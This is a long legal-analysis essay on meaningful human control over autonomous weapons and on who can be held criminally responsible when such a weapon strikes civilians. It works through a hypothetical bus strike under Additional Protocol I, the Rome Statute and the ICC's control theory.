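# Meaningful human control over military AI and responsibility for war crimes

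## The law, the weapons and the problem of responsibility

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should keep enough influence over a weapon's use of force to guide it and to answer for it. States have discussed it at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, mostly in connection with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. States still disagree about what meaningful human control requires. Part of the idea's appeal comes from criminal law. A soldier who unlawfully shoots civilians can be put on trial, but it is much less clear who the defendant would be if a machine had selected the target.

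Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy armoured column. He sends an autonomous weapon over a stretch of road and sets it to strike tanks. After it has circled for an hour, its sensors detect a vehicle, its software matches the vehicle to a stored profile of a tank, and it attacks. The vehicle is a bus full of civilians. The commander did not want to hit a bus or know that the weapon was about to hit one, and neither did the operator at the console or the engineers who wrote the recognition software. Has anyone committed a war crime?

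### Three bodies of law

Humanitarian law governs how states, armed groups and their members conduct themselves in armed conflict, including what they may attack and how much care they must take. International criminal law allows courts to punish individuals for war crimes and other international crimes. A war crime is a serious violation of humanitarian law for which a court can punish an individual, but many violations are not crimes.

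Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaches an international obligation must answer for it, and the humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) notes that this holds equally when the wrongful act involves artificial intelligence. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2022) describes state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as complementary: a state answers collectively for the conduct of its agents, while a criminal court judges one person's guilt.

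Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the rules on attacks, a party to a conflict that violates the treaty must pay compensation "if the case demands", and it is responsible for all acts that members of its armed forces commit. The article does not mention intent. A state could therefore owe the passengers' families money for a strike for which nobody goes to prison, provided that the strike violated the treaty and counts as an act of the state's soldiers.

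### The rules on attacks

Some military powers, including the United States and Türkiye, never joined Additional Protocol I, but most lawyers regard the core of its rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state. Under the principle of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object whose nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

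A tank is a military objective by its nature, while a bus is normally a civilian object but can become a military objective through its use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law and comments on how states apply it, has considered a similar case. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that had carried military personnel but had returned to purely civilian use before the weapon struck it. Because the status of such objects can change, the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The commander in the present case followed that restriction, but the weapon still misidentified the bus, because limiting the type of target does not prevent a weapon from mistaking one object for another.

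Article 51 contains the protection of civilians themselves. Its plainest rule is that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". It also bans indiscriminate attacks, and the definition of these matters a good deal for autonomous weapons. An attack is indiscriminate if

- the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective,
- it employs a method or means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or
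- it employs a method or means whose effects nobody can limit as the Protocol requires,

and if, as a result, it is of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. A user who activates a weapon that cannot tell buses from tanks on an ordinary road falls under this ban, whatever he hopes the weapon will hit. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) goes further and likens the use of a system whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain to "blind firing". A weapon that confuses the two once in ten thousand encounters is a harder case. The Protocol sets no acceptable error rate, for machines or for gunners.

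Article 51 also treats an attack as indiscriminate if its expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This rule of proportionality concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a breach. The rule fits the bus case awkwardly because it covers civilian losses that accompany a strike on a military objective, as when a shell aimed at a tank kills people in the house next to it. In the bus case there was no military objective, and the weapon attacked the bus itself.

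Article 57, on precautions, sets out a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. It then places specific duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the objectives are military. They must also take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods to avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack that they can expect to be disproportionate. Where several objectives would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. An attacker must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and must cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one".

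These duties depend on someone looking at the target. With a rifle or a guided bomb, the person who verifies the target usually does so shortly before firing. The commander in the bus case did so an hour early, and only for tanks in general. The ICRC argues that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon is activated, since nobody makes any assessment after that. On this view, the user must be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will be lawful, allowing for changes that the user can reasonably foresee. The ICRC concedes that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. Its reading places a heavy burden on the commander, especially on a road that buses use, and he can meet it only if he keeps the area small and the time short.

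### Why a violation need not be a crime

Scholars disagree about whether the strike on the bus violates humanitarian law. The lawyer Abhimanyu Jain argues from international practice that an attacker who hits a protected target through an honest and reasonable mistake has not broken the ban on attacking civilians. Gaeta and Bo are not fully convinced in *Introduction*, the opening essay of the special issue on autonomous weapons and criminal responsibility that included Jain's article. They point out that the ban has express exceptions, such as for civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, and that mistake is not among them. Error is also not on the general list of circumstances that excuse a state from responsibility. If Jain is right and the commander's mistake was reasonable, the families have no claim against the state under that ban, and a prosecutor cannot base a case on a violation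 of it. The treaty's wording supports Gaeta and Bo, and under their reading the state remains responsible even when everyone acted in good faith.

Even if the strike was a violation, a prosecutor would have to prove more to establish a war crime. Article 85 of the Protocol lists the "grave breaches" that states must punish and that count as war crimes. They include making civilians the object of attack, and launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian loss. Both require that the accused acted "wilfully" and that the attack caused death or serious injury. People died in the bus case, but a prosecutor would still have to show that the accused acted wilfully.

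The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), has its own list in Article 8. For wars between states, the crimes of unlawful attack that bear most directly on the bus are these:

- intentionally directing attacks against the civilian population or against individual civilians who take no direct part in hostilities,
- intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects, and
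- intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause incidental civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated.

The Statute's wording differs from the Protocol's in small ways that matter in court. For a disproportionate attack, the Statute requires that the harm be "clearly" excessive and that the accused knew it would follow, while Article 51 requires only that excessive harm was to be expected. Prosecution is easier in another respect, because a prosecutor at the ICC need not show that anybody died in an attack directed at civilians. The Statute contains no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, though judges in war crimes trials have sometimes inferred from the indiscriminate way an attack was carried out that the attacker was aiming at civilians. The Statute's list of crimes is shorter for civil wars and omits disproportionate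 attack.

Precautions are missing from both lists. As Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) points out, failing to verify a target or to suspend an attack breaches the duty of precaution, but neither the Protocol nor the Rome Statute makes that breach a crime. A commander who orders ordinary artillery fire on a vehicle he takes for a tank, without bothering to have anyone check, has broken Article 57. If the vehicle turns out to be a bus, his state may have to pay compensation, but he will probably not face a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, because he believed he was firing at a tank. Courts have not been uniform on how much less than intent might satisfy the mental element, the state of mind that a crime requires. Carelessness in war often goes unpunished by international courts, and did so long before weapons contained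 software.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Militaries already use autonomous weapons in the sense used here. The ICRC's examples include close-in weapon systems. One such system, the Phalanx on American warships, is a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor watches and can stop it. According to the ICRC, militaries now mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars or warships, tend to use them where there are no civilians, and nearly always have an operator supervising in real time. The weapon on the road also targets a military object but differs in all the other respects. The ICRC sees practice moving in that direction, with more kinds of targets, more varied surroundings and more offensive systems such as loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they find something to attack.

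A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or analyses data while a person decides on the attack. A current example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military and NATO use. It combines data from satellites, drones and other sources, marks possible targets on a map and helps staff to match a target with a weapon. If such software had marked the bus as a tank, a person would still have had to approve the strike. A prosecutor could start by investigating that person, but he may have approved the strike because the screen showed a tank and he had thirty more targets to review. Gaeta and Bo say these systems raise concerns about responsibility because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it sufficiently.

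No treaty in force defines an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sort the proposed definitions into two families. The United States and the ICRC hold what the paper calls the standard view, on which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This broad class includes missile-defence guns and even landmines, which nobody would call intelligent. Other definitions demand more, for example that the system can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, or perhaps rewrite its own rules. Lundgren and Wood object that nobody could lawfully field a weapon that reprograms itself unpredictably, so a demanding definition settles the legal debate before it has begun. The objection is a good one for present purposes, because a fixed program with a poor tank profile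 would have killed the same people in the bus case without learning anything in flight.

The nearest thing to an agreed text dates from 4 September 2026, when the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) reached consensus on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026). The wording resembles the American definition but adds that the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final negotiations, the chair called it a "working characterization" based on what a system is capable of, regardless of its intended purpose. He also explained that a weapon counts if it receives only a class of targets and determines for itself which objects in that class to engage. A weapon set to strike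 tanks meets this test. Türkiye put on record that it regards the text as descriptive. *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reported that the talks that followed in November ended without binding rules.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap*, a 2004 paper about learning machines in general. He held that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person has control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts about how it will behave and being able to choose between alternatives in light of them. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if he ignores the manual, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine misbehaves although the operator followed it. But a machine that learns from experience can come to act on rules that neither of them wrote or can predict. Matthias thought it unjust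 to blame either one. In his view, society would have to stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not close.

Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied this idea to weapons in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*. He argued that no one could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmer cannot foresee what the system will do once it acts on its own experience, the commanding officer does not control its choice of target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Since Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

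Lawyers adopted the phrase "responsibility gap" but changed its meaning. Matthias's gap depends on learning and unpredictability. The gap in criminal law can arise without either, because the crimes of unlawful attack require a guilty state of mind, and a commander lacks one when the harm results from a simple recognition error. The legal gap also arises more easily than the philosophical one because a court needs a particular defendant, a particular crime and proof. The bus case may well therefore leave a gap in criminal law even if several people deserve some moral blame.

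A death for which nobody is guilty does not always show a defect in the law. If a shell with a faulty fuse lands on a bus, most people would call it an accident and would not demand a new theory of guilt. The best argument for treating autonomous weapons differently is probably about scale and choice. A faulty fuse is a rare mishap in a process that a person otherwise directs. An army that lets weapons select targets has deliberately handed over the decision at which most unlawful attacks go wrong, and nobody then makes that decision with the knowledge or intent that the crime requires. Whether anyone is criminally responsible for the harm still depends on what the commander knew about the weapon when he activated it.

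Some scholars think the worry about a responsibility gap is misplaced, or at least directed at the wrong body of law. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) accepts that some military AI may cause conceptual difficulties for individual responsibility, but writes that autonomous weapons would only "ostensibly" produce a gap, and approaches the problem through state responsibility. That approach would get victims' families compensation, but it would do nothing about a commander who saw the weapon's poor test results and launched it anyway. States agreed to punish individuals for war crimes because they did not think compensation was enough.

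The call for a duty of human control comes from this problem. If prosecutions fail because nobody knew what the weapon was about to strike, or because nobody could have stopped it, one remedy is to require that somebody know and be able to stop it. Marta Bo's contribution to the special issue makes this argument. As Gaeta and Bo summarise it, people must be able to supervise, intervene and halt an attack if courts are to punish those who fail to halt an unlawful one. If an operator had been watching the road with a working abort button, a court could examine his failure to press it. But the usefulness of control for prosecutions does not by itself create a legal duty to keep it. Criminal courts ordinarily judge the facts as they are and acquit when an element of the crime is missing. A lawyer who wants to derive a duty of control from the law of war crimes has to show why that law should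 also oblige armies to conduct attacks in a way that allows someone to be convicted.

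## What "control" means in weapons policy and in criminal law

Arguments for a duty of human control often start from the premise that criminal law already depends on control. Bo (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls control a "cardinal notion" of criminal law and names several doctrines that use it. But the word has different meanings in those doctrines, and the campaigners who coined "meaningful human control" were writing about weapons policy. A commander can have control in one sense and lack it in another, so an argument that switches between senses is invalid.

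### From a British campaign to Geneva

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes, director of the British disarmament group Article 36, according to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*. The group, which shares its name with the provision of Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons, set out the idea in April 2013 in *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy. A minister had just told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensors, and considered this legal if the controlling system properly assessed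 the rules on attacks.

The minister and the ministry could both be right if choosing the mission counts as control. Article 36 replied that somebody sets the parameters for every autonomous weapon, and that this alone is "clearly not sufficient human control". The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude such minimal control. The commander in the bus case had chosen a type of target, tanks, and a stretch of road, and he had little more control than that once the weapon was in the air.

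Article 36 asked for control over "individual attacks". It accepted that one attack may cover several objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that need timely thought about the target, the surroundings and the effects. Among other things, it wanted the operator to know why the system had proposed any specific object as a target, and the commander did not know why the system had proposed the bus.

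The paper said little about criminal trials. It mainly argued that rules such as proportionality require moral judgment from people who are free to break them, and that leaving this judgment to software would change the nature of the law. Article 36, which coined the phrase "meaningful human control", also conceded that existing rules do not explicitly require such control over every attack, which was one reason it wanted a treaty. Such a duty could still be implicit in the law.

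Many diplomats who took up the phrase in the CCW talks dropped the reference to individual attacks. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), pointed out that speakers might now mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks. People can have one of these kinds of control without another. A warship's crew, for example, controls its missile-defence gun as a system, although nobody examines each incoming missile before the gun fires.

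Project Ploughshares reports that Heather Roff, a researcher who helped Moyes refine the concept, later came to think it meant a direct physical control that nobody expects of weapons in general. She thinks militaries control force largely through processes, rules and institutions. She also worries that people will prefer older and more harmful weapons simply because a human presses the button. She has a point, since an artillery crew cannot call back a shell. But the shell lands roughly where the crew aimed it, whereas the weapon over the road selected its own target.

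### Loops, oversight and judgment

With a human "in the loop", the system cannot attack until someone approves. With a human "on the loop", the system attacks by itself while someone watches and can veto. Both terms describe a person's place in a process, but not whether that person understands what is going on. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". The person may also have too little time to do more than press the button. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*, give the example of a drone pilot who has a split second to decide on a strike.

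An officer who approves a decision-support system's proposal after a two-second glance is in the loop but hardly has meaningful control. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon for ten minutes against a lone warship in an empty stretch of sea arguably does have meaningful control, even with nobody in the loop, because he knows what the weapon will find there.

"Human oversight" usually means monitoring a system and stepping in when it goes wrong. The European Union uses the term in its AI Act, which does not apply to purely military systems. An official who audits a weapon's error rates every month also oversees it in a more general sense, but has no influence over any particular attack.

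The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is slightly older than Article 36's. It appears in a 2012 Pentagon directive, which requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply such judgment to the use of force. The Pentagon kept the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that the United States avoids "control" because the word might imply constant human input. An American delegation in Geneva gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but approves its recommendations by reflex, with little or no judgment. It added that people can also implement their judgment through automation.

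Article 36 used almost the same picture of a person pressing a button to argue for control with more substance, while the Americans concluded that control was the wrong thing to ask for. Both are right that pressing a button is not enough. They disagree over whether judgment exercised in advance, when people design, test and launch a weapon, can replace judgment about a particular target. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which is the trust one can place in its performance. The directive relies heavily on indirect control, through testing of hardware and software. It also provides that a weapon should break off, or seek further human input, if it cannot complete an engagement in line with the operator's intentions. That safeguard would probably not have saved the bus, because the software had no sign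 that anything was wrong.

The choice of words is also political. Project Ploughshares reports American fears that requiring meaningful human control would invite scrutiny of existing systems and slow down weapons valued for their speed. Britain has settled on "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. The Australian Army Research Centre quotes a briefing in which Article 36 treats "appropriate" or "necessary" human judgement or involvement as the same idea as meaningful human control, or a similar one. This flexibility may help diplomats agree, but it is risky in a legal text because a person can be involved in an attack without controlling anything. Berenice Boutin and Taylor Woodcock still find the notion of meaningful human control relatively indeterminate and want it to cover military AI beyond autonomous weapons, in a chapter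 presented in the Asser Institute's *New Publication on Meaningful Human Control*.

### Control over one's own act

The most basic kind of control in criminal law is control over one's own conduct. If a stranger grabs a man's arm and swings it into a bystander, the man has not committed an assault. Bo describes the general principle that people are to blame under criminal law for what they intended or foresaw and for what lay within their control. This control covers both the act and the chain of causes from the act to the harm. Anyone can have it, and the relevant time is when the person acts.

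This account covers weapons too, because people have always used objects to act. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) argues that a person who deliberately makes an AI system strike civilians uses it as a tool, much as he would use a gun.

The commander in the bus case controlled the launch. Nobody forced him to order it, and without it the weapon would not have been over the road. His control over what followed is less clear. A rifleman knows roughly where the bullet will go, but the commander knew only that the weapon would attack whatever matched its profile of a tank. Bo thinks that an autonomous process between the human act and the harm inevitably affects foreseeability, and so makes causation and the mental element hard to establish. Coco, however, cites Marco Sassòli for the view that autonomy does not necessarily break the chain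 of causation, since people ultimately define how the system functions.

Both views have some merit. The deaths would not have happened without the launch, but they also depended on the bus company's timetable, and nobody would say that the company controlled the strike. A court would want a closer connection than that between the launch and the attack on this particular vehicle. At the ICC, that connection matters more than the one between the attack and the deaths, because the crime of directing an attack against civilians does not require that anyone died.

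### Control over the crime

The ICC uses control in a second way, to decide who counts as a principal. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, principals are people who commit a crime "as an individual, jointly with another or through another person". People who order, encourage or assist the crime are usually accessories. Judges need a way to tell the two groups apart when dozens of people contribute to an atrocity, and the person who fired the shot did not always play the most important role. In the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, the pre-trial judges linked joint commission to joint control over the crime, according to Human Rights Watch's *Confirmation of Charges*. On this theory, a principal is someone who controls whether and how the crime takes place.

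Lubanga's trial shows how the test works. The judges found that he and others had agreed to build an army to dominate Ituri, a district in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Building an army is not a crime in itself, but this plan led to the recruitment of children under fifteen and their use in combat. Lubanga was commander-in-chief, helped to plan operations and supply the troops, encouraged children at a training camp to join and used some as bodyguards. On appeal, he argued that joint commission requires personal and direct participation in the crime.

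The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Thomas Lubanga Dyilo against his conviction* (2014) rejected this. The appeal judges held that a joint perpetrator is someone who makes an essential contribution within a common plan, "with the resulting power to frustrate the commission of the crime". The contribution can come at the planning or preparation stage. The plan need not aim at a crime, but the crime must be a virtually certain result of carrying it out. The judges reasoned that absolute certainty about the future is impossible, but that a mere risk is not enough.

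The case against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo, whom prosecutors accused of leading the militias that attacked the village of Bogoro in 2003, also involved control over an organisation. In the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the confirmation of charges* (2008), the judges explained that a leader can commit a crime through a hierarchy in which subordinates are replaceable and comply with orders almost automatically. Brutal training can also produce such compliance. The leader does more than order the crime, because he "essentially decides whether and how the crime would be committed". When two leaders divide the essential tasks between them, each has joint control if he could frustrate the crime by not performing his own. These tasks can include designing the attack, supplying the weapons or moving the troops into position.

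In 2012 the trial judges acquitted Ngudjolo because the prosecution had not proved that he commanded the fighters at the time. In 2014 they convicted Katanga, but only as an accessory, after a majority found insufficient proof that he had the kind of control over the militia that the theory requires.

Several judges have objected to the theory itself. In a separate opinion on the International Criminal Court (ICC) trial judgment against Lubanga (2012), Judge Adrian Fulford called the control test "unsupported by the text of the Statute" and an unfair burden on the prosecution. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert, in a 2012 concurring opinion at the ICC, traced it mainly to German legal doctrine. In 2006, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal had refused to recognise a similar form of joint perpetration in customary law, a point that lawyers raised in the ICC's Katanga proceedings (2008).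 The 2014 appeal judgment has largely settled the matter for the ICC, but a lawyer who based a general duty of human control on this theory would be relying on one court's method of classifying defendants.

For autonomous weapons, the most useful part of the theory is the power to frustrate the crime. A person has this power if the crime would fail without his contribution, even if he made that contribution months before the attack. The commander in the bus case had this power because he could have prevented the strike by leaving the weapon on the ground, although he could do nothing once the weapon had found the bus. Control over the crime therefore does not require an abort button or real-time supervision of the weapon.

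The ICC's language about automatic compliance seems to suit robots, which carry out orders more reliably than any militia. Some scholars would therefore treat a commander who uses an autonomous weapon as committing the crime through it. But the Statute refers to acting through another person. Coco objects that an AI system "*is* an instrument" rather than something used "like an instrument", so the user would be a direct perpetrator. He concedes that the distinction matters little, because the user would be a principal either way.

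Joint control matters more when several people misuse a weapon together. Coco imagines a data analyst who hides a targeting system's false positives, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike. Each is a principal if all three act intentionally within a plan that is virtually certain to lead to a crime, and know the facts that give them joint control. There was no such plan in the bus case, and the engineers who wrote the recognition software wanted it to find tanks.

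### Effective control over subordinates

Criminal law also deals with control over other people. A superior can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, provided he had effective control over them. Coco quotes the usual definition of effective control, the "material ability to prevent or repress the commission of the crimes" or to report them to the competent authorities. This means real power, including the power to respond after a crime, so a superior who learns of an atrocity the next morning must still act.

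A weapon does not fit this relationship well. A commander can discipline a soldier or hand him over to a prosecutor, but he can only repair a machine or stop using it. The doctrine also presupposes that the subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine cannot do because it has no guilty mind. Coco relies here on Alessandra Spadaro's *A Weapon Is No Subordinate* and agrees that controlling a weapon differs in kind from controlling people. Some scholars would extend the doctrine to cover autonomous systems. In the bus case, the commander had effective control over the operator at the console, but the operator had not meant to attack civilians either.

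The senses compare as follows.

| Sense of control | What the person controls | Who can have it | When it matters | Can a weapon be its object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | A weapon's use of force; for Article 36, each individual attack | Planners, commanders and operators | Before the attack and, on many accounts, during it | Yes |
| Control over one's own act | One's own conduct and what follows from it | Anyone | At the time of acting | Yes, as a tool |
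| Control over the crime | Whether and how a crime takes place | Principals, alone or together | From planning to execution | Only as a means of committing the crime |
| Effective control | The conduct of subordinates | Military and civilian superiors | Before, during and after the crime | Probably not |

### Who controlled the strike on the bus?

The commander had more control than one might expect, since he launched the weapon voluntarily, could have prevented the strike by keeping it on the ground, and had authority over the operator. But he lacked the knowledge and continuing influence that Article 36 demands. An American lawyer might still say he exercised an appropriate level of judgment, if the weapon had passed its tests and he had good reason to expect tanks on that road.

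This is a difficulty for the argument that criminal law implies a duty of control. If a prosecution of the commander fails, the most likely reason is that he did not know the target was a bus. Bo could answer that full control includes being able to foresee what one's act will cause. This answer has some merit, since a surgeon operating in the dark is not really in control of the scalpel. But the argument then depends mostly on foresight, which lawyers normally discuss under intent and knowledge.

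The operator had even less control. If his console showed him the weapon's position but gave him no way to call it back, he could not have influenced the strike after launch. He is still an obvious person to blame, because he was at the screen when it happened. *Humanity in war*, a 2024 article in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, warns that a legal system unable to cope with autonomous machines may hold no one accountable, or may hold users responsible for outcomes they had little influence over.

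In another hypothetical case, an enemy specialist who wants civilians to die has secretly corrupted the weapon's training data so that it identifies buses as tanks. Coco discusses a similar case and would treat the specialist as a direct perpetrator, provided that corrupting the data counts as an "attack". The specialist never commanded or operated the weapon, and nobody on the side that launched it had meaningful human control over the strike. A court would still have a defendant who intended the deaths and caused them, so criminal responsibility can exist without meaningful human control. An operator can also have every means of control without being criminally responsible, because he may make an honest mistake about what he sees.

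### Acquaviva on the ICC's theory and drone swarms

In *Crimes without Humanity*, Guido Acquaviva (2023) examines how meaningful human control relates to two ICC doctrines, superior responsibility and control over the crime. He finds meaningful human control difficult to define and apply consistently, partly because AI-driven decisions are complex and opaque. Gaeta and Bo single out his discussion of whether, and how far, meaningful human control can be linked to the control theory the ICC uses to identify perpetrators.

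The link between the two ideas seems loose. Under the ICC's theory, judges sort the participants in a crime by asking which of them controlled it. Advocates of meaningful human control want to ensure that somebody has enough control over an attack, whether or not it is a crime. An army could satisfy the ICC's test through decisions made entirely at the planning stage, which is what Article 36 wanted to rule out. Both ideas assume that responsibility should depend more on real influence over events than on physical closeness to them.

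Acquaviva also argues that technologies such as drone swarms make it increasingly hard to establish a causal link between human conduct and harm. The drones in a swarm operate autonomously and coordinate without central control. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more than human biopolitics of swarming*, notes that critics already discuss robot swarms as weapons that would undermine meaningful human control. The war in Ukraine has made the problem more pressing. According to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It*, Ukrainian and Russian systems are doing more of the targeting and final guidance themselves, as electronic warfare cuts the link between operator and drone.

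Suppose the commander had sent thirty small drones over the road instead of one weapon. Each drone compares its sensor data with signals from its neighbours, and no person or central computer assigns the targets. One drone misreads the outline of the bus, two others with a worse view adopt its classification, and a fourth attacks because it is closest. An investigator might find no single decision that explains the strike. The programmer of the recognition software could show that one drone alone would not have fired, and the programmer of the coordination software could show that the drones had shared their data as intended.

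The commander's decision to launch the swarm is still a cause of the strike, since the bus would have been safe without it. But the strike is much harder to connect with any particular person's decision about targets. The ICC's test of essential contribution would probably be harder to meet as well. Engineers build swarms to keep working when parts fail, and the more redundancy a swarm has, the fewer people there are without whom the attack would have failed.

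The user's knowledge might sometimes provide a basis for holding him responsible. Coco cites Acquaviva on the view that a person can be responsible when he knows that a criminal result will occur in the ordinary course of events, for example because he deploys a system in an environment it was not trained for and where it predictably fails. A commander who sends a swarm trained in open desert into a city might fall under this rule. The rule is less helpful when the failure arises from interactions that nobody had seen before.

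Acquaviva concludes that criminal law may help to set standards of accountability after the event, but that states need new legal frameworks for the changing nature of human control. Judges can rule only after an attack, and only when they have a defendant and enough evidence. This can take years, and Lubanga's conviction became final eleven years after the last of the crimes he was charged with. Judges also cannot invent an offence, because the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A conviction would influence later commanders and the lawyers who advise them, but it would come too late to protect the passengers whose deaths led to it.

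Bo expects more from criminal law. She thinks its conditions for responsibility can help determine, before anyone uses the weapon, what meaningful human control should consist of, so that a court could fairly attribute responsibility if things go wrong. To that end, she wants states to adopt a treaty obligation to ensure such control and translate it into specific legal duties for individuals.

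## Whose act is the attack: user, machine or programmer

Criminal courts convict people for what they did, or for what they failed to do when they had a duty to act. So before a court considers what the commander in the bus case knew, it must identify conduct of his that fits the definition of a crime. This is easy when a soldier fires a rifle, because he pulled the trigger. But if the weapon is autonomous, a defence lawyer can argue that the commander only sent out a machine, and that the machine attacked the bus. If the court accepts that argument, the case against the commander fails whatever he knew, and the prosecutor has to look for the act in the machine or among the engineers who programmed it.

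### Act, circumstances and result

The material element of a crime, or *actus reus*, is its outward part. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) follows the conventional division into act, circumstances and result. Every crime requires an act or omission, many also require certain circumstances, and some require a result. Riding off on a bicycle is an act, but it can be theft only if the bicycle belongs to someone else, which is a circumstance. Murder requires a result, the victim's death, and the prosecutor must prove that the accused caused it.

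Attacking civilians is a grave breach under Article 85(3) of Additional Protocol I only if it causes death or serious injury. Under Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute, it is enough that the accused directed an attack and that its object was civilians taking no direct part in hostilities. States discussed adding a requirement of death or injury when they drafted the Elements of Crimes, which sets out for ICC judges what each crime consists of, but decided against it. Lawyers therefore call the offence a crime of result under the Protocol and a crime of conduct under the Statute.

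| | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(i) | Additional Protocol I, Article 85(3) | In the bus case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Directing an attack | Making an attack | The commander has the weapon launched |
| Circumstances | The object of the attack is civilians, and the act is linked to an armed conflict | The same | The vehicle is a civilian bus, in a war |
| Result | None | Death or serious injury | Passengers die |
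| Causation | No result, so nothing to prove | The attack caused the death or injury | The strike killed the passengers |

A prosecutor has to prove causation, the link between an act and a result, only where the definition of the crime includes a result, and this could decide a trial. If enemy shells hit the same road ten minutes after the strike and nobody recovered the bodies for a week, a prosecutor under the Protocol would have to show beyond reasonable doubt that the weapon, and not the shelling, killed or seriously injured the passengers. That would require doctors, metal fragments and access to the road. Under the Statute, the weapon's video of the attack might be enough for this part of the case. If the weapon had fired at the bus and missed, there could still be a crime under the Statute, but no grave breach of the Protocol. Gaeta quotes Acquaviva's observation that having to prove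 deaths complicates investigators' work and may change a prosecutor's whole strategy.

Under either treaty, the prosecutor must still connect the accused with the attack itself, and autonomy makes that connection look doubtful.

### The user's act

Gaeta thinks the attack is the act of the user, by which she means the operator or commander who decides to employ the weapon. The treaties describe the criminal act as directing, making or launching an attack. A person who employs an autonomous weapon in a military attack does this, she argues, even though an algorithm identifies, selects and engages the target. However advanced the weapon is, it remains a means of warfare that people use against other people.

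Gaeta applies the same reasoning to what the Pentagon calls unintended engagements, in which a weapon attacks a person or object that its user did not mean to attack. The user still performed the act, and the system's failure explains how the criminal circumstance, a civilian target, came about. She points out that the same holds for conventional weapons. If a missile's guidance fails and it homes in on a hospital, people still attribute the attack to the crew rather than the missile. The prosecution may well fail, however, on the separate question of what the crew knew and intended.

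Gaeta argues that "directing" an attack against civilians does not mean aiming it at them, which would answer a defence that the commander aimed at tanks. The Elements of Crimes list the directing of an attack and the civilian object of the attack as separate items, and she says this division would make little sense if "directing" already meant aiming. The Elements also require that the accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack. This supports her reading, because the drafters had no reason to add a requirement of intent if the act already contained it.

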